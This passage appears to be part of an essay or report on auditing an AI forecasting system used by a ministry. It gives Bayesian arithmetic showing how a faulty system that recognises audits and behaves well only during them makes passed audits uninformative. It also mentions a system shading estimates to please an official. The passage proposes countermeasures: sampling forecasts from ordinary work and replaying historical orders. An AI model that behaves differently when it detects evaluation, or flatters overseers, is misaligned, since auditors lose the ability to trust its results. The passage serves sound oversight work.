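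Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system keeps belief and obedience separate in ordinary use. Suppose also that a system that keeps them separate would pass the audit 95 per cent of the time, and a faulty one would pass 20 per cent of the time if it treated the audit as ordinary work. A pass would then raise her confidence to 83 per cent. If the faulty system recognised half of all audits and behaved well in those, it would pass about 58 per cent of the time, and a pass would raise her confidence only to 62 per cent. If it recognised every audit, a pass would not change her confidence. A failure would still be informative, because a system that adjusts its estimate to please an official during an obvious test probably does so at other times.

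The best remedy is to take as many measurements as possible from ordinary work. The ministry already needs forecasts of appeals, staffing and costs, and it can request them at random times before and after real orders. An auditor can then work out the chance of failure each forecast implies without asking questions that sound like an audit. For the comparison of work, she can replay old orders with their original files, after removing anything that reveals how they turned out. If the system predicts 980 wrongful stops in the audit but only 820 in its monthly staffing plan, she should give more weight to the staffing plan.
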